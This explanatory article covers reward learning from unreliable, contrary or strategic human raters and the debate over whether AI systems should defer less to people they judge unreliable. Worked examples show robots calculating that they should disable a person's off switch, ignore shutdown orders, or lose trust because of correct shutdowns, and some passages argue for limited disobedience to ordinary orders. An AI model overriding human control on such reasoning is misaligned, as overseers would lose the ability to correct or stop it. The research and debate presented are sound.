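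Developers face the same difficulty when they train language models by **reinforcement learning from human feedback**. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. These people, called teachers or raters, differ in care, knowledge and honesty, but most systems treat their answers as if one person had given them all. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three influential projects did this even though raters and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

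### The rationality parameter

The standard model assumes that a teacher has a hidden score, or utility, for each option and tends to choose the option with the higher one:

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)).

The gap is the difference in utility between the two options. The **rationality parameter** β measures how reliably the teacher's choices follow the teacher's preferences. With a gap of 1, a teacher chooses the better option 52% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if β is 1, and 99% if β is 5. Teachers make more mistakes when the gap is small. With β at 1, the teacher chooses the better option 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

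A low β can mean that a teacher is tired, careless or badly informed, and the model doesn't distinguish between these causes. In its usual form, where β is never negative, it also can't represent a teacher who misleads on purpose.

### What choices cannot reveal

The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, so the robot can learn that product but not β or the gap separately. Suppose one worker strongly prefers desk delivery (a gap of 2) but answers carelessly (a β of 0.5), while another has only a slight preference (a gap of 0.5) but answers carefully (a β of 2). Both products are 1, so both workers choose desk delivery 73% of the time, and the robot couldn't tell them apart however many times it repeated the question.

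The robot can compare teachers if it assumes that they all have the same utilities. The formula implies that

β × gap = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where *P* is how often the teacher chooses the better option. This comes to 1.0 for a teacher who chooses it 73% of the time and 2.9 for one who does so 95% of the time. If the gap is the same for both, the second teacher's β is about three times the first's. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on two simulated teachers with βs of 0.01 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, so a typical error was about 0.25. That is small enough to tell these two teachers apart, but not two similar ones.

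The direction of a preference is just as ambiguous. A teacher who wants desk delivery but tends to say the opposite has a negative β. With a β of −1 and a gap of 1, this teacher chooses desk delivery 27% of the time, as does a sincere teacher with a β of 1 who wants the parcel held.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and list the person's actions. The observer therefore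 cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. Whatever the observer does to help, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations are about as short as possible. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule, and another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The true explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, and its program is longer by only two minus signs.

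They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record the size of every human bias. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on that argument.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes routinely, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may be calling because she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand. Evidence of how she decided could show which explanation is right, but only if the observer knows what her thoughts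 refer to.

An AI system therefore needs at least one assumption from outside the data. One option is to assume that β is positive, meaning that people choose what they want more often than not. This rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which people have the opposite preferences and usually choose against them. But the assumption fails when a bias leads most people to choose the worse option, because the system then mistakes the bias for a preference.

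### Choosing which teacher to ask

If a system knows its teachers' βs, the most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfectly rational teacher always chooses the better option, which shows which option is better but not by how much. A teacher with a β of 1 chooses the better option 62% of the time if the gap between the two is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so how often this teacher makes mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

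Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with β values from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. For each of 100 questions, the system picked the teacher whose answer it expected to reduce its error most. It learned the preferences more accurately than systems that always picked the most rational teacher or picked one at random. It favoured rational teachers at first, to learn which features people liked, and less rational ones later, to learn how much people liked each feature.

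Freedman and colleagues added fees for consulting teachers and a task for the agent to do while it learns. In their **hidden utility bandit**, there are items with hidden utilities, "arms" that each produce items with unknown probabilities, and teachers, each with a known β and a fee. At every step the agent either pulls an arm or pays a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. When it pulls an arm, it receives an item's utility but sees only which item it got, not what the utility is. It tries to collect as much utility as possible after fees, with earlier gains counting for more.

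In one test, the agent recommends a conference to a student, who then reads a paper from it. In the researchers' example, papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, averaging 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, averaging 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The student ranks the three types in the same order in both cases, so the agent has to learn how much their values differ.

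The researchers' algorithm, **active teacher selection**, assigns a probability to every candidate combination of utilities and arm contents. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each item or answer. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures to estimate which action would lead to the highest total, whether that is making a recommendation or asking a particular teacher a question.

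Across 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the algorithm earned more on average and learned the utilities more accurately than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. When it could decide when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to find the best conference. The comparison with the fixed-period methods favored the new algorithm, though, because those methods relied on a professor with a β of 0.01, who would pick an application paper over a theory paper only 52% of the time.

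In a second test, the "teachers" were Covid tests and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. A symptom survey cost $1.20 and had a β of 0.36, while a laboratory test cost $62 and had a β of 2.54. Active teacher selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. The fixed-period methods also identified it but spent much more on testing. An agent that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than active teacher selection, although it never learned which vaccine worked. Learning this was worthwhile for future patients, but the benefit during the trial didn't cover the cost of testing.

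Both tests were small simulations in which all the teachers had the same utilities. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to consult some groups of people less than others.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

When several people answer the same questions, a system can estimate their reliability from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. The method estimates the probability of each possible answer from everyone's current error rates, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats.

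Suppose three raters judge a long series of comparisons. One is an expert who is right 95% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the system starts from the majority vote, the expert agrees with it 83% of the time and the others 76%, so she looks only slightly better. When she disagrees with both of them, the probability that she is right is

0.83 × 0.24² / (0.83 × 0.24² + 0.17 × 0.76²) ≈ 33%.

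The system then credits her with a third of a correct answer and each of the others with two thirds, and recalculates everyone's accuracy. Dawid and Skene call this procedure slow but sure. In the fifth round, its estimate of the probability that she is right in such cases passes 50%, and the estimate keeps rising slowly towards the correct figure of 89%.

The full method keeps a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true answer. This lets it correct for a rater who calls too many comparisons a tie, much as PRep corrected for an optimistic courier.

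Judging raters' reliability by how often they agree is misleading when they make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model can. If seven raters in ten always prefer the more confident answer, the three who check the facts will look unreliable whenever that answer is false.

There may also be no correct answer against which to judge a rater's reliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters' responses reflect stable preferences, others reflect weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference at all. Even when preferences are real, they may differ between raters, and a developer then has to decide whether to aim for an average, a separate model for each group or something else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this choice among the field's open questions. Estimating reliability doesn't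 settle it, and may lead the system to treat a minority's values as errors.

### Unreliable raters in language model training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to training language models. Their main dataset had 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, who judged which of two responses was more helpful or called a tie. A rater's reliability score was their average probability of giving the right label across the three possible true labels. The scores averaged 0.65. Most of the very low scores belonged to raters who had judged few comparisons, so those scores were weak evidence of carelessness.

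The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties and left them out of training. When every vote counted equally, 12% were classed as ties. The method also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. If all the raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

The table gives the percentage of answers from one 8-billion-parameter model that beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two automated tests. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

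| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, equal weights | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, least confident comparisons removed | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Estimated labels and agreement weights | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels. On Arena-Hard, removing the comparisons that raters felt least sure about produced about half the gain, without estimating how reliable the raters were.

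Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, the full approach improved the AlpacaEval score in all 12 combinations and the Arena-Hard score in 10. The second dataset didn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed judgments as one person's, all the second-listed judgments as another's, and so on. The improvements on that dataset therefore aren't evidence that the method recognised reliable individuals.

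### Contrary raters

A rater who is consistently wrong is useful if the system knows to reverse their answers, as with the deceptive doorman. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) gave each rater a trust number that works like β but can be negative. The system learns these numbers together with the reward. A rater's number rises if they agree with the reward learned so far, moves towards zero if they guess, and becomes negative if they consistently disagree, which reverses their answers.

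The mirror-image problem arises here too, because reversing the reward and every trust number leaves the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so the first update is in effect a majority vote. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one contrary one, the system learned the right reward every time. With one reliable rater and three contrary ones, it learned the reverse every time and distrusted the only reliable rater.

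They also trained simulated robots with three reliable raters and one contrary one. On a sweeping task, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, while a robot that trusted all four equally almost never did. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three guessers with a contrary rater raised the score from 263 to 533, because the system could learn from reversed answers but not from guesses. This advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

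These raters were programs, and the contrary ones opposed the true reward on every kind of comparison. When a contrary rater answered honestly at random at least half the time, the system gave it a trust number near zero or slightly above. A rater who was honest about most comparisons but lied about the few that mattered would probably keep a positive number, because the method gives each rater only one number.

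Developers can check raters against answers they already trust instead of relying on a majority. The system needs to learn only which of two opposite interpretations of the ratings is right, so a few such answers could be enough. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Because this test measures agreement with the researchers, it cannot catch errors that raters and researchers share.

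### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may answer falsely to get the system they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one rater cares only about speed and another only about detail. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on detail. If both raters are truthful, a system that maximises their total satisfaction chooses A, which gives each of them 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as the second likes it, their views on detail cancel out and the system chooses B, which gives the first rater 0.75 and the second 0.

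The first rater's answers can be perfectly consistent, which would imply a high β. The system can't tell this rater from someone who sincerely dislikes detail.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that a method that protects completely against such raters, by never rewarding lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

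One compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each feature and take the median. Suppose three raters value detail at 1, 0.8 and 0. If the third claims −1 instead, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.27, but the median stays at 0.8. Because the estimates are uncertain, the system plans for the least favourable plausible median.

Under this method, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater judges more comparisons. The result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. These guarantees hold only if satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, the system can adjust each feature independently, and every rater's comparisons cover the options well. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test the method on real raters or language models.

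## Should an AI system defer less to a person it has found unreliable?

A machine that has found a teacher careless can give that teacher's answers less weight. It could also give less weight to the teacher's instructions to stop. **Deference** means letting someone else's decision stand instead of acting on one's own judgement. Researchers disagree about whether a machine should defer less to people who have been unreliable.

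### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a person and a robot whose plan may help or harm her. The robot can carry out the plan without asking her, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit her, and being off gives her a benefit of 0.

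A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and it would lose by waiting if she might stop the plan by mistake. An uncertain robot can gain by waiting because the person knows her own preferences. If she always decides correctly, she stops only harmful plans, so waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices and is strictly better if the plan might be either good or bad.

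Leaving the off switch connected can help the robot only because the person's decision to use it depends on the plan's value. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would never do better by leaving it connected.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the plan is worth +1 with a probability of 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Acting alone is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits for a person who judges correctly with probability *q*, she lets a good plan through with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*. Waiting is therefore worth

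0.7 × q − 0.3 × (1 − q) = q − 0.3.

This exceeds 0.4 only if *q* is greater than 0.7, the chance that the robot's own guess ("the plan is good") is right. In this simple case, the robot should defer to anyone whose judgement is better than its own.

The robot can estimate *q* from the person's record with the beta formula. The table starts with eight right decisions and one wrong, then adds more wrong decisions.

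| Right and wrong decisions | Estimate of *q* | Value of waiting | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The second additional error takes the estimate just below the threshold, and the third takes it clearly below. The robot now calculates that it would serve the person best by disabling her switch.

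Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI system should sometimes defer less to an unreliable person. They describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could keep the robot deferring by making it less confident. A robot that gave its plans a 0.6 chance of being good would still wait for a person whose reliability it estimated at 0.64. But if its plans were in fact good 70% of the time, it would earn 0.34 per plan by waiting, instead of 0.40 by acting on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

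Counting right and wrong decisions can also underrate a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Suppose a plan gains 1 with a probability of 0.95 and loses 10 otherwise. A robot that acts alone gains an average of 0.45 per plan. A person with a rationality parameter of 1 recognises a gain of 1 only 73% of the time, but she almost never misses a loss of 10. The robot gains an average of 0.69 if it waits for her decision, even though she judges only 74% of plans correctly and the robot's own guess that a plan is good is correct 95% of the time.

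### The case for disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis from shutdown to ordinary orders. At each step in the model, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much she cares about each feature of an action. The robot has to learn this from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

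"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of a person, acting on its best estimate of her preferences, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Blind obedience is the best policy only if she never makes a mistake. Suppose an office worker always wants parcels at her desk but presses the wrong button one time in ten. A robot that has learned her preference can bring the parcel to her desk whichever button she presses, while an obedient robot takes it to the wrong place whenever she presses the wrong button.

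In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage over blind obedience grew as it learned. Its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best. With an unreliable person, the robot's eventual advantage was larger, but the robot took longer to learn what she wanted.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's model is correct, so Milli and colleagues also tested robots with mistaken models. A wrong estimate of the person's reliability did no harm to a robot that adopts whichever preferences make her orders most probable. The error makes all her preferences look stronger or weaker by the same proportion, so the robot still chooses the same action. The same error can harm the theoretically optimal robot, which also uses prior beliefs about her preferences. It could also harm the simpler robot if that robot learned from several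 people, because it would have to decide whose orders should count for more.

Missing features did more damage. Suppose the office worker asks the robot to hold her parcels whenever she is in a meeting, but the robot's model doesn't include meetings. It will treat these orders as mistakes and interrupt her. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still outperformed the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

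They also proposed a test for missing features. If the simpler robot has heard only one order, it can almost always find preferences that would justify that order, so it should obey. The robot therefore follows every order during a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and checks whether it would have chosen the same action after hearing each order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

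Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a machine's uncertainty about a person's preferences doesn't protect her from a programming error. In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In one machine in ten, a reversed sign makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 or 54. This machine is uncertain, as recommended in the analysis of the off-switch game, but both values it considers possible are higher than the safe action's, so it ignores her orders, including an order to shut down.

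The faulty machine causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no case can gain more than 2, the person would do better not to use the machine. If the designer instead makes every machine obey a shutdown order, she can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can avoid situations where the shutdown button works may do so, even for a trivial gain.

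Carey also showed how a faulty machine could pass Milli and colleagues' test. If its software treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse one, the machine appears to predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, then does the wrong thing every time afterwards. It will never shut down if shutting down is the better of the two actions.

Carey's preferred solution is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no reason to remove the module. Carey thought such a design was feasible but didn't provide one.

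### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

A machine may also have reason to bypass a person who never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

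| Her system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which type of code it has. Her best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that a question means new code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

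In this case, the assistant could tell her the type of code before she decides. She would then run only compatible code, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that the same holds whenever a machine can pass on everything it has observed. When communication is limited, however, letting the machine say more can make it defer less. So can giving the person more information. If a machine learns a low *q* for someone, the reason may therefore be that it hasn't told her enough, not that her judgement is poor.

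Deference also depends on the downside of asking and on what else the machine can find out. At an estimate of 0.82, waiting is worth only about 0.12 more than acting alone, so a delay that loses more than that removes the benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the off-switch result therefore depends on where the machine gets its information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

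### Should trust affect human control?

One argument for deferring less to unreliable people is that a system that always obeys will carry out mistaken and malicious orders. Milli and colleagues say that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. A system that ignores how people have behaved in the past also can't learn that someone with access to its controls is trying to do harm.

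Opponents can reply that the trust estimate may be wrong, and that an attacker can deliberately lower it. In the worked example, a witness can stop the robot from deferring by inventing two errors. Such false blame ordinarily harms a seller or a doorman, but here it would remove a person's control over the machine.

A machine can also lose trust in someone because she corrects it. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that each of its plans is good. A person has judged eight plans out of eight correctly, so the robot estimates her reliability at 0.9. The plans then become harmful, and she rightly switches the robot off every time. The robot never sees what the plans would have done, so it judges her decisions by its own beliefs. Using Bayes' rule, it calculates a 69% chance that the first shutdown was right, and adds 0.69 to its count of her correct decisions and 0.31 to its count of her mistakes.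 After six correct shutdowns, its estimate of her reliability has fallen to 0.79, below its 80% confidence in its plans, so it stops waiting for her. The robot could avoid this by also becoming less sure of its plans, but only if its designer had allowed for the possibility that they were getting worse.

The theorems in favour of disobedience assume that the machine's model is right, but people need an off switch mainly for when it is wrong. This is a serious objection to letting learned trust weaken a shutdown order. It has less force for ordinary orders, especially when the machine can check the results afterwards and undo its mistakes. A machine could therefore refuse a suspicious order to act while still obeying an order to stop.

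Stopping isn't always safe, since a car that halts on a motorway endangers its passengers. But designers can keep a toddler from stopping the car by deciding in advance who may use the switch, so the car doesn't need to estimate anyone's reliability. A machine that judges a person unreliable could also consult more people instead of acting alone. If three people are each right 64% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right just over 70% of the time, which is just enough to make deference worthwhile in the worked example.

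### Trust assigned by role

Developers of widely used AI assistants assign authority largely by role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers who build products on the models, and instructions from users. Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. If a developer sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, the tutor should not give a pupil the full solution just because the pupil tells it to ignore its instructions.

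This ranking doesn't depend on how often a user or developer has been right. The assistant can still question an instruction. For example, if a user tells it to follow a company web page that says to turn off a security check, it should ask for confirmation first. It may also push back against a poor decision, but should respect the user's final choice. The document forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals. Autonomous work must have a time limit, and any other agents the assistant uses must obey requests to stop. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes in the document's August 2026 update concerned other subjects.

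OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't train models to obey only the instructions the models consider good for society. OpenAI says this would make it a judge of morality on a very broad scale. The company also argues that explicit rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and give the public something definite to criticise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it gives human oversight special protection. Claude's first priority, above its other ethical principles, is not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this does not mean "blind obedience, including towards Anthropic", but Claude should not actively undermine a properly authorised person who tells it to stop, even if it is confident that the person is wrong. Anthropic's reason is similar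 to Carey's: training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs that no one has noticed.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Assigning authority by role protects that authority from false reports about a person's record, but the system has to know who really holds the role. Someone who steals a developer's password gains the developer's authority and, under a purely role-based system, would keep it until a person revoked it, no matter how many bad instructions they gave.
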